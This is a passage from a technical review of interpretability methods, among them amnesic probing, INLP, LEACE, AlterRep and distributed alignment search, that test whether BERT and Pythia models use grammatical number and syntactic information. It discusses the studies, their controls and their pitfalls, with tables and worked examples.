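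|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The result for coarse part of speech is fairly convincing, since removing it lowered performance by 32 points, while the random edit lowered it by only 4. Phrase boundaries were clearly decodable (always guessing the most common label scores 59%), but removing them did no harm. The evidence about dependency labels is poor because removing them took out nearly the whole space, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

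Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not predict the damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87). But the raw damage depends heavily on how many directions INLP removed. Subtracting the damage from the random edit raises the correlation to about 0.6, and with six properties neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The phrase boundaries therefore support their claim better than the correlation does. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the edits differed so much in size.

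They also ran the test on BERT's training task, predicting hidden words. Accuracy was 57% before any edit. It fell to 33% after removing coarse part-of-speech information, and to 55% after removing random directions. For dependency labels, accuracy fell to 4.7% with either edit, so the comparison doesn't show whether BERT uses them.

Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners (words like "the") from 82% to 17%, but on nouns by only 9 points. This makes sense if BERT uses part of speech, because knowing the part of speech leaves few candidates for a determiner but thousands for a noun. Among 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT wrongly predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

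### Where BERT uses grammatical number

General word prediction depends on many properties. Lasri and colleagues chose a task that a model cannot solve without the property they removed. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences, used INLP to remove grammatical number at one position and one layer, and checked whether BERT still preferred the correct verb form. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

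| Layer | 0–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at the subject noun | 27–32 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at the hidden verb | 0–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing random directions lowers the score by at most 6 points at layer 0 and 1 point elsewhere. BERT thus depends on grammatical number at the noun in the early layers and at the verb's position in the late ones. In layers 9 to 12, deleting the noun's number has no effect, although the number can still be decoded there.

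BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. The probe directions for the two were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles later. Even similar directions would not have shown that BERT treats the two alike, so Lasri and colleagues also swapped the projections, removing the verb encoding at the noun's position and the noun encoding at the verb's position. Neither removal hurt agreement. The swap is also a useful control because it removes directions that carry real grammatical information about other words. The damage therefore depends on removing the encoding that matches the word at that position.

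Researchers blocked attention between positions to see how the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb. The drop was only about 10 points when they prevented the verb's position from attending directly to the subject over a range of layers, but up to 40 when they prevented every word from attending to the subject. Much of the information must therefore travel through other words in the sentence.

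This helps explain the results for layers 7 and 8, where number is decodable at both positions but removing it at either one causes a drop of at most 9 points. If number is missing at the verb's position in layer 8, later layers can presumably still get it from elsewhere in the sentence.

### Features that accompany the property

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe has found the property itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that a probe can also pick up features that merely accompany the property. They prove this for probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, such a probe will give weight to another feature that also separates those nearest examples, because this widens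 the margin. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the other feature as well.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had built to ignore the property. One classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" did not vary in presence across its training examples, so it had no reason to rely on them, and removing negation should not have affected it. But when they removed negation using INLP fitted to data in which negation and contradiction were correlated, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. By the logic of amnesic probing, this drop would show that the classifier had used negation.

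INLP can also fail to remove the target property. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the property to remove was sentence length. Stopping INLP when accuracy first fell, a natural precaution, could leave the classifier more dependent on length than it had been at the start, because the first projections had mixed length features with number-word features.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, object that such criticisms concern whether someone could retrain a model to use the removed property, whereas amnesic probing tests what an existing model already uses. This objection is only partly fair to Kumar and colleagues, who trained their classifiers for each task beforehand but kept them fixed during the removal. Their result still holds for a fixed model. The random-direction control would not reveal the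 error, because random directions rarely align with the accompanying feature.

### Removing less

Part of the damage comes from INLP's many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaces INLP's series of probes with mean projection, which removes a single direction, the difference between the means of two classes. For grammatical number, this would be the mean hidden state of plural subjects minus that of singular subjects. On word vectors, mean projection blocked linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the relations between other words less.

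Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one direction can be enough. The average score that a linear probe gives to the plural states is the score it gives to their mean. They prove that if the plural and singular means are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the states altogether, and that the converse is also true. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal with the smallest possible average change to the states. For a property with two values, its formula comes down to

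h′ = h − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where μ is the mean of all the states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Both methods shift each state along δ. Mean projection always takes the perpendicular route onto the null space, while LEACE uses the correlations between coordinates to decide how far to shift.

Neither method solves the problem of accompanying features. In the earlier invented example, at checkpoint B, h₁ recorded the subject's number and h₂ the nearest noun's, and the model used only h₂ to choose the verb. Suppose the two numbers match in seven of eight sentences in ordinary text. The mean state is then (1, 0.75) for plural subjects and (−1, −0.75) for singular ones, so δ points partly along h₂. The effect on "the keys to the cabinets", where h = (1, 1), is as follows.

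| Edit | State after the edit | score(are) − score(is) | Odds for "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Mean projection | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.32 | 1.4 to 1 |
| LEACE | (0, 0.25) | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |

The preference for "are" nearly disappears, although the network never used the subject's number. Any complete linear removal must alter h₂ here, because a probe can partly read the subject's number from it. Choosing sentences in which the two nouns match only half the time avoids this problem. The means are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so both methods delete only h₁ and the output stays the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing (2026)* considers a related remedy, removing a property separately within each class of the main task.

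In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with all three methods. Each cell shows word accuracy in percent after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. Unedited BERT scored 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
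| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repetition with INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property for both dependency labels and fine part of speech. Fine part of speech had passed this control in the original study, where INLP removed 585 directions, but in the repetition INLP removed 765, almost the entire space. With mean projection and LEACE, which removed between 12 and 45 directions, all three properties passed. The repetition therefore supports the claim that BERT uses this information, though apparently much less than the original study suggested. Removing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered performance by 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

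The random control is still too lenient, because it matches the number of directions but not the size of the edit. In the hidden-word version of the experiment, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between original and edited states, where 1 means the vector's direction is unchanged. For dependency labels, it was 0.81 after mean projection and 0.97 after the random edit. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning (2026)* uses a stricter control for LEACE on BERT, a random edit matched in energy (roughly, how much of the states it removes).

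The choice of removal method also affects the layer at which the property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE deleted 17.

Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also apply it to every layer at once. In the largest Pythia model, removing part of speech this way raised the prediction error from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while random removal raised it only to 0.63. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the edited model did worse than a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies, which would score 2.66. Some of the damage probably comes from disrupted processing rather than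 the missing information.

### What linear removal leaves behind

Hidden states can still encode a subject's number when the singular and plural means are equal. Suppose plural subjects produce the states (h₁, h₂) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular ones produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. Both means are (0, 0), so a linear probe fails and LEACE has nothing to remove. But the product h₁h₂ is 1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one, and a later layer could compute it.

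Information removed from one layer of a network can become readable again in later layers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations (2026)* reports that after LEACE removed information about an input's background, a refitted linear probe scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could read the background again. Elazar and colleagues had found a similar recovery in BERT when the input words were visible. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

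Nonlinear methods can remove more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure (2025)* describes a method that makes a property harder to recover the fewer dimensions it preserves. *MANCE (2026)* is designed to limit side effects by keeping edited states close to those the model naturally produces. But if the hidden states determine the whole sentence, as Pimentel and colleagues argued, removing every trace of the subject's number would mean removing the information that the subject was "keys". Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent all nonlinear classifiers from recovering a property without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise.

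It is unclear what a successful removal should look like. Canby and colleagues deleted subject number from BERT's last layer and used separate probes to check the result. Ideally, these probes would then assign equal probability to singular and plural. On a scale where 1 means complete removal, the removal method INLP scored only 0.33. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the goal, because the probes were never trained on a subject without number. English has "boy" and "boys", but no form of the noun that is neither singular nor plural. The model's later layers were never trained on such a state either, so they may respond to it in ways that have little to do with number.

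### What a drop means, and what its absence means

If performance drops after the removal, the model's output depends on something in the deleted directions at that position and layer. To attribute the drop to subject number, we also need to know that a random edit of the same size does less harm, that the sentences used to fit the removal did not confound the subject's number with that of the nearest noun, and that the errors are in agreement. Lasri and colleagues come close to this standard, since they measured agreement directly and ruled out general damage by exchanging the noun and verb projections. But the subject's number was still correlated with that of nearby nouns in their natural sentences, so the result at the verb's position may partly reflect the number of those nouns.

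Even a drop in accuracy due only to the removal is weak evidence of how the model uses the information. A model that has lost the subject's number might default to the more common verb form and still be right in many sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts removal with activation patching, which inserts information from another input and tests whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour.

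If removing linearly decodable information does not lower accuracy, the model did not need that information at that point for that task. It may still have used the property earlier. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, but in the hidden-word experiments, removing them had the largest effects in layers 5 to 7. Later layers may also restore the information, or the model may hold a second copy of it. The evidence that a model does not use a property would be stronger if the information were removed at every layer and relevant position, and nonlinear probes also failed to recover it.

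The test is harder to interpret when it is applied to successive checkpoints. If training spreads grammatical number over more directions, INLP will delete more of them at later checkpoints and may do more damage, even if the model relies on number no more than before. LEACE avoids this problem because it deletes one direction for a two-valued property at every checkpoint. Neither method can lower accuracy at an early checkpoint where the model always chooses the singular verb, so the lack of a drop there does not show when the model starts to use number.

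## What happens when the decoded information is changed to its opposite?

If a model uses the subject's number to choose the verb, removing that number from the hidden states should make the model do worse, but many other kinds of damage would have the same effect. Replacing the number with its opposite should also shift the output in a predictable direction. Changing "plural" to "singular" in "the keys to the cabinet" should raise the score of "is" relative to "are", and the reverse change in "the key to the cabinet" should lower it. General damage is unlikely to produce both shifts. On a balanced set of sentences, a model that has lost the subject's number should choose the right verb about half the time, while a model that has received the opposite number should nearly always choose the wrong one.

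### Moving states along a probe's gradient

Giulianelli and colleagues used replacement to correct a network's mistakes. In sentences where their LSTM went on to prefer the wrong verb, it had often encoded number poorly from the subject onwards. They therefore paused it just after the subject and applied their diagnostic classifiers to its internal states. They moved each state a small step in the direction that brought the classifier's prediction closer to the true number, then let the network read the rest of the sentence. For a linear probe, the simplest form of this step is

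h′ = h + η (y − p) θ

where y is the correct label (1 for singular, 0 for plural), p is the probe's probability for "singular", θ is its weight vector, and η sets the size of the step. Giulianelli and colleagues used η = 0.5, so if the subject is singular and p is 0.3, the state moves by 0.35θ.

Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with random content words. The first gain is only three sentences out of 41. The second is 18 out of 369, which is firmer evidence. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network scored "suggest" slightly above "suggests" before the edit and clearly below it afterwards, while its scores for the words in between hardly changed. But the edits always pushed towards the correct grammatical number, and the researchers report no random edits of the same size for comparison.

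Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, applied the idea to a whole parse, the analysis of how the words of a sentence group together. They chose sentences with two valid parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They trained some probes to predict each word's depth in the parse tree, and others to predict the distance in the tree between each pair of words. Then they used gradient descent to move BERT's hidden states towards one parse or the other, until the probe's error stopped falling.

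Edits made with a three-layer distance probe changed BERT's predictions as expected. In layers 4 to 21 of 24, edits toward the parse that calls for "were" raised the probability of plural verbs more than edits toward the other parse did. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also predicted the trees well. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of parse, and the researchers suggested that this model might not use syntax.

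Using two valid parses is a strength of this design because neither edit requires an ungrammatical answer. However, gradient descent through a nonlinear probe can change a hidden state in ways that are hard to describe or limit.

### Flipping the relative-clause component

AlterRep is a linear edit that is easier to control. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, built it on INLP, the series of linear probes behind amnesic probing. For one probe direction w of length 1, AlterRep produces two versions of a hidden state:

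h⁺ = h − (h · w) w + α |h · w| w

h⁻ = h − (h · w) w − α |h · w| w

The first two terms remove the component along w, as in amnesic probing. The last term adds a component back on the chosen side of the probe's boundary. With α = 1, a state on the other side moves to its mirror image, and a state already on the chosen side does not move. The main experiments used α = 4 and eight directions.

The property was whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". The researchers hid this verb and edited the state at its position. The h⁺ version falsely encodes the verb as inside the clause. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, it should now make the verb agree with "officers".

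This prediction is demanding because being inside a clause favours neither verb form by itself. The same edit should favour "are" in this sentence and "is" in "The officers the skater loves are happy", and it should do nothing when both nouns have the same number. An edit that merely made BERT prefer plural verbs would not produce this pattern. The sentences used to fit the directions were also all in the past tense, to keep number agreement out.

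Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much of BERT's combined probability for "is" and "are" went to the wrong verb. In sentences whose nouns differed in number, the wrong verb's share averaged 8% before any edit. The h⁺ edit, which encodes incorrectly that the verb is inside the relative clause, raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, in layer 7. The h⁻ edit, which encodes correctly that the verb is outside the clause, lowered it by up to 2 points, and by up to 16 in sentences that BERT had got wrong before the edit. Sentences with matching nouns or without a relative clause showed no significant change, and edits in random eight-dimensional subspaces did not produce the predicted pattern.

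Probes classified whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy in all 12 layers, but the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. The effect was also modest, since a rise of 14 points from 8% still leaves BERT favouring the correct verb most of the time. Either BERT also uses other information or the edit missed part of the encoding.

### Steering and interchange interventions

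Steering means adding a vector along a chosen direction to a hidden state:

h* = h + c a

Here a is a direction of length 1 and c is the strength, which the researcher has to choose. A small value may leave the output unchanged even if the model uses the direction, and a large one may create a state unlike any the model normally produces. AlterRep's α has the same problem. At α = 8, the edit began to cause errors in the control sentences too.

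An interchange intervention takes the size of the change from another input. The researcher runs the model on a base sentence and a source sentence, and gives the base state the source's value along a:

h* = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · a) a

Suppose the base is "the keys to the cabinet", with state (2, 1), and the source is "the key to the cabinets", with state (−1, 3). The first coordinate records the subject's number, and the second is larger when the nearest noun is plural. The output reads the state with weights (1, 0.5), so score(are) − score(is) is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the base. With a = (1, 0), the calculation is

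h_source − h_base = (−3, 2)

(−3, 2) · (1, 0) = −3

h* = (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

and the new score is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model switches from "are" to "is". Other edits of the same base state give different results.

| Edit | State | score(are) − score(is) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.5 |
| Removal of the component along a | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Steering with c = −1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
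| Interchange along a | (−1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Copying the whole source state | (−1, 3) | 0.5 |

After removal, the model still chooses "are" because the second coordinate favours it. Copying the whole source state also brings in the plural "cabinets", which outweighs the singular subject. Only the interchange along the direction *a* fully changes the subject's number and leaves the rest of the base state unchanged.

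### Learning the direction from the model's outputs

The interchange needs a direction, and a probe may supply the wrong one, since it learns to predict labels without regard to what the model does with them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from the model's outputs. For subject number, it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and start with a random direction a.
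2. Draw a base and a source sentence, and work out which verb would be correct if the base had the source's subject number.
3. Carry out the interchange along a and measure how little probability the model gives to that verb.
4. Adjust a by gradient descent to raise this probability, while keeping the model's weights fixed.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then test the final direction on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the edited model gives the expected output. If the source and the base always differ in subject number, a direction that always reverses the verb's number will score well, so the set should include pairs where the verb should stay the same. The subject and the nearest noun should also vary independently in number, or DAS may find a direction for the nearest noun's number instead of the subject's.

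DAS can learn several directions at once by fitting a rotation of the hidden state and exchanging a few of the rotated coordinates. Because it directly optimises the effect on the output, it can find directions that a probe would miss, but a high score on the training pairs also proves little.

### Reversing subject number in BERT

Hao and Linzen obtained a much larger effect on agreement than AlterRep had. They fitted INLP directions b₁ to b₈ for grammatical number, using states at the subject's position, and edited each state according to

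h̃ = h − α [(h · b₁) b₁ + … + (h · b₈) b₈]

Setting α = 1 removes the number component, and α = 2 reverses it without changing its size. The main results use α = 5, which reverses it and makes it four times as large. The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teacher admires is happy".

BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of cases before the edit. Reversing the number information at every position in layer 8 made it choose the wrong verb in 84.6% of cases. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the information, because erasing it should lower accuracy only to about 50%. Reversing it at the subject's position alone lowered accuracy to 57.5%, so by this layer much of the information was at other positions in the sentence.

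The reason became clearer when Hao and Linzen separated the sentences by type. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. In such sentences, editing the subject's position had no effect, even when they also edited the position of "admires". The near-total reversal described earlier, from editing the subject alone, occurred only in sentences without this second cue.

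The results were similar in 25 other copies of BERT, trained from different random starting weights. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted these words as well as before. Editing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, by 52.8. However, this comparison doesn't control for the size of the edits. Words without grammatical number probably have only a small component along the number directions, so the edit hardly moves them.

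Hao and Linzen conclude that a linear encoding of subject number determines BERT's choice of verb. The evidence is good for these sentences, but a component four times its normal size may be outside the range that usually occurs in BERT. Editing every position probably also reverses the other noun's number, so the layer 8 result shows that BERT uses linearly encoded number, but not that it uses only the subject's.

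### When the model has a second copy

A replacement can fail even though the model uses the property, because the probe may read one copy of the information while the later layers read another. One variant of the earlier three-checkpoint example showed this. To look for such duplication in BERT, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, estimated how much information each half of a hidden state contains about a word's depth in the parse tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and the whole state 2.7. If the halves held separate information, the whole would contain 4.8 nats, so most of the information must be in both halves.

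Their remedy is a dropout probe, which is trained on hidden states that each have a random portion of their coordinates set to zero. Because any one copy of the information may be missing, the probe learns to use all the copies, and gradient descent through the probe then changes all of them.

Edits made with these dropout probes also worked where earlier ones had failed. Edits using depth probes now shifted BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The question-answering model, in which Tucker, Qian and Levy had found little effect, now changed its answers to match the chosen parse. For example, the answer to "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" depends on whether "the women" starts a new clause. The two studies used BERT models of different sizes, but Tucker and colleagues also ran ordinary probes on the smaller models and found weak or noisy effects, as before.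 Some of the improvement came from training the probes for longer. The dropout probes parsed less accurately than the ordinary ones, so better parsing doesn't explain the improvement.

They also gave the question-answering model the correct parse of difficult sentences, and its answers improved. In two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit moved the predictions by more than one percentage point. These models may not use syntax for that task, or may use it in a form the probes did not detect.

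A dropout probe spreads its weight over every informative coordinate, including features that merely correlate with syntax, so edits made with it may change more than the parse.

### When the edit opens a dormant pathway

The opposite error is an edit that changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

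y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first also records x, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Now take the direction a = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units and leaves out the third. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the interchange gives

h_source − h_base = (4, 0, 4)

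h* = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 0 + 4 + 1 = 5

The edit takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and transfers it to the dormant second unit, which passes it on. The output is therefore exactly what it would be if this direction carried the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeats one of the names in an unfinished clause like "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used DAS to find directions that encode which of the two names comes first, one in the feed-forward network of a single layer and one in the residual stream just after it. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the change makes the model score the wrong name higher than the right one on average.

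| What they exchanged | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One direction in the feed-forward network had a considerable effect, but exchanging the whole state had no effect in that direction, which is suspicious. Removing the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero also eliminated most of the effect, though this should make no difference if the direction carries the signal.

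Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also apply the test of dropping the ignored part to the tiny network's third unit, which plainly carries the signal. The unit fails the test, since the interchange then moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

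This calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the interchange formula requires, moves the output all the way to 5, and the same is true of the misleading direction. Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, so the test does not distinguish them in this network.

Wu and colleagues have a better argument about GPT-2. They say that DAS found no relevant structure in the feed-forward network, because the direction it found there flipped 4.2% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components may contribute to one decision and three like this one would be enough to change it. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where DAS directions flipped 70% of predictions in one study and 74.8% in the other. Wu and colleagues add that researchers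 should fit a direction on many examples and test it on different ones, which Makelov and colleagues did not do in a second experiment, on factual knowledge.

Most of the agreement experiments edit the residual stream, where dormant pathways seem to be less of a problem. A simple precaution is to also replace the whole state with the state from a source sentence that differs from the base only in the subject's number. If replacing the whole state has no effect but changing a single direction does, the single-direction edit is probably activating a dormant pathway.

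### When the alignment can fit anything

DAS normally looks for a linear direction, but a model might encode number nonlinearly. One could instead use a neural network to transform the hidden state, exchange some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without a limit on this transformation, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, so the test cannot show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, in each layer, every possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.

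Their experiments also include networks that cannot do the task. They tested Pythia models on the same kind of sentence with two names. The hypothesised algorithm works out the order of the names and then outputs the one that is not repeated. With a powerful nonlinear transformation, interchange intervention accuracy was near 100% even for models with random weights. For Pythia-410M it stayed near 100% at every checkpoint, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

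A very powerful alignment, like a very powerful probe, can thus produce a flat curve from step 0, even though it intervenes on the model. Sutter and colleagues note that their proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting, but the experiments reached near-perfect scores on held-out examples, so separate test data alone don't solve the problem.

A curve of interchange accuracy over training therefore needs the same safeguards as a probe curve. Researchers should restrict the alignment to a few linear directions and run the same procedure on the untrained network. They can also use control tasks with arbitrary labels, as the CausalGym benchmark does for DAS. However, a test restricted to linear directions may miss a nonlinear encoding that the model uses, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex an alignment to allow.

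### Removal and replacement compared

Canby and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit directly, on agreement in BERT. They scored each method on how completely it changed the subject's number, according to separate probes, and on how little it disturbed the number of the noun just before the verb. They call the harmonic mean of the two scores the method's reliability, which is low if either score is low. The table gives the last-layer results for each method at its best setting. The gradient method in the table is the best of three that move states along the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

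| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Other noun preserved | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers here, so the difference comes from how each method uses them. AlterRep also had the strongest effect on behaviour. At most settings, it made BERT, which started at 98.6% accuracy, choose the wrong verb almost every time. The comparison somewhat favours AlterRep, because the probes used to check the results were never trained on states without grammatical number. But the model's later layers weren't trained on such states either, so the advantage is probably real.

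Even the best score, AlterRep's 0.72, means that changing the subject's number also altered the encoding of the other noun. That may have caused some of the wrong verbs, which leaves some doubt about agreement. Canby and colleagues deliberately left the natural correlation between the two nouns in the data used to fit the edits.

The ranking also changes with depth. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. If an effect of grammatical number appears only in late layers with one method, the reason may be that the method works better there. The same problem could arise across checkpoints if training changes how linear the encoding is.

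## Why would a network hold syntactic information that it does not use?

In BERT's late layers, a probe can still decode a noun's number at the noun's own position, but deleting that information there does not affect the model's prediction of the verb. Training changes a language model's weights only to improve its predictions, so the presence of information that the predictions do not need requires an explanation. Several mechanisms could produce it, and how to interpret a probe curve depends on which one is responsible.

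### Properties that could not help during training

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data where a grammatical property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. The task was to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences had a singular main subject, about 102,000 of the original 393,000. They made a similar version with only past-tense verbs and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they also trained networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

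The table gives probe accuracy in percent for one of their LSTMs; guessing would give 50%. Some networks started from word vectors pretrained on a large corpus, and others started from random vectors.

| Property | Trained word vectors: ordinary data | Trained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
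| Subject number | 78.6 | 79.5 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| Object number | 74.8 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 64.3 |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference to how well the probe could decode it. The filter's labels for subject number agreed with those of the probing benchmark only 88% of the time, but a few missed plurals would hardly explain such similar scores. None of the probe's test words appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorised their labels.

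The experiment is good evidence that a network can encode a property its task does not require. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the networks it tested were older and smaller and did not predict words. A model trained on ordinary English does need subject number for some of its predictions, so the question is whether it needs that information where the probe finds it.

### Number comes with the word

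The trained word vectors account for much of the accuracy in the table. Their training had already given similar vectors to words with similar grammar, and the networks passed this information on. Ravichander and colleagues therefore warn that a probe on such a network measures the combined results of two training processes.

A language model learns its own word vectors, but there too the word alone determines the grammatical number of most nouns. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found 1,700 nouns whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens in the vocabulary of Pythia-70M. "Child" and "children", for example, are separate tokens, so each has its own vector before the first layer. Some of these vectors already contain a component that seems to mark plural nouns that refer to people.

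Yao and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Pythia-1B. For each attention head at the subject, they replaced the contribution from the subject's own position with its average value. The model's preference for the correct verb form fell only from 3.48 to 3.43. Their circuit carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, but attention at the subject does little to create that information.

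A high probe score at the noun doesn't show that any attention head carries the noun's grammatical number to the verb, so the verb's position is the better place to probe.

### What later layers leave in place

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so if the grammatical number component of a noun's state is 1 after the third layer, it stays 1 until a later layer changes it. Training will produce a layer that subtracts this component only if leaving it there makes predictions worse. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that vectors with hundreds of dimensions can absorb many additions with little loss if the added vectors are nearly orthogonal.

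This may be why a noun's number stays decodable in BERT after the verb's position has received it. It also fits a finding by Solinsky and Pakhomov, who studied Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found features that separate singular from plural nouns, then replaced each feature's value with its value in a matching sentence where the noun had the other number. Changing some of these features shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, but other features that mark plural nouns had no effect on the verb. The test covered only verb forms, so the remaining features might affect other words, such as a later "they".

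Leftover information may also take up very little of the hidden state. Probe accuracy does not measure this, so Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual procedure. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from labelled properties. They fit it with all the properties and again with one left out:

contribution = unexplained variance without the property − unexplained variance with all properties

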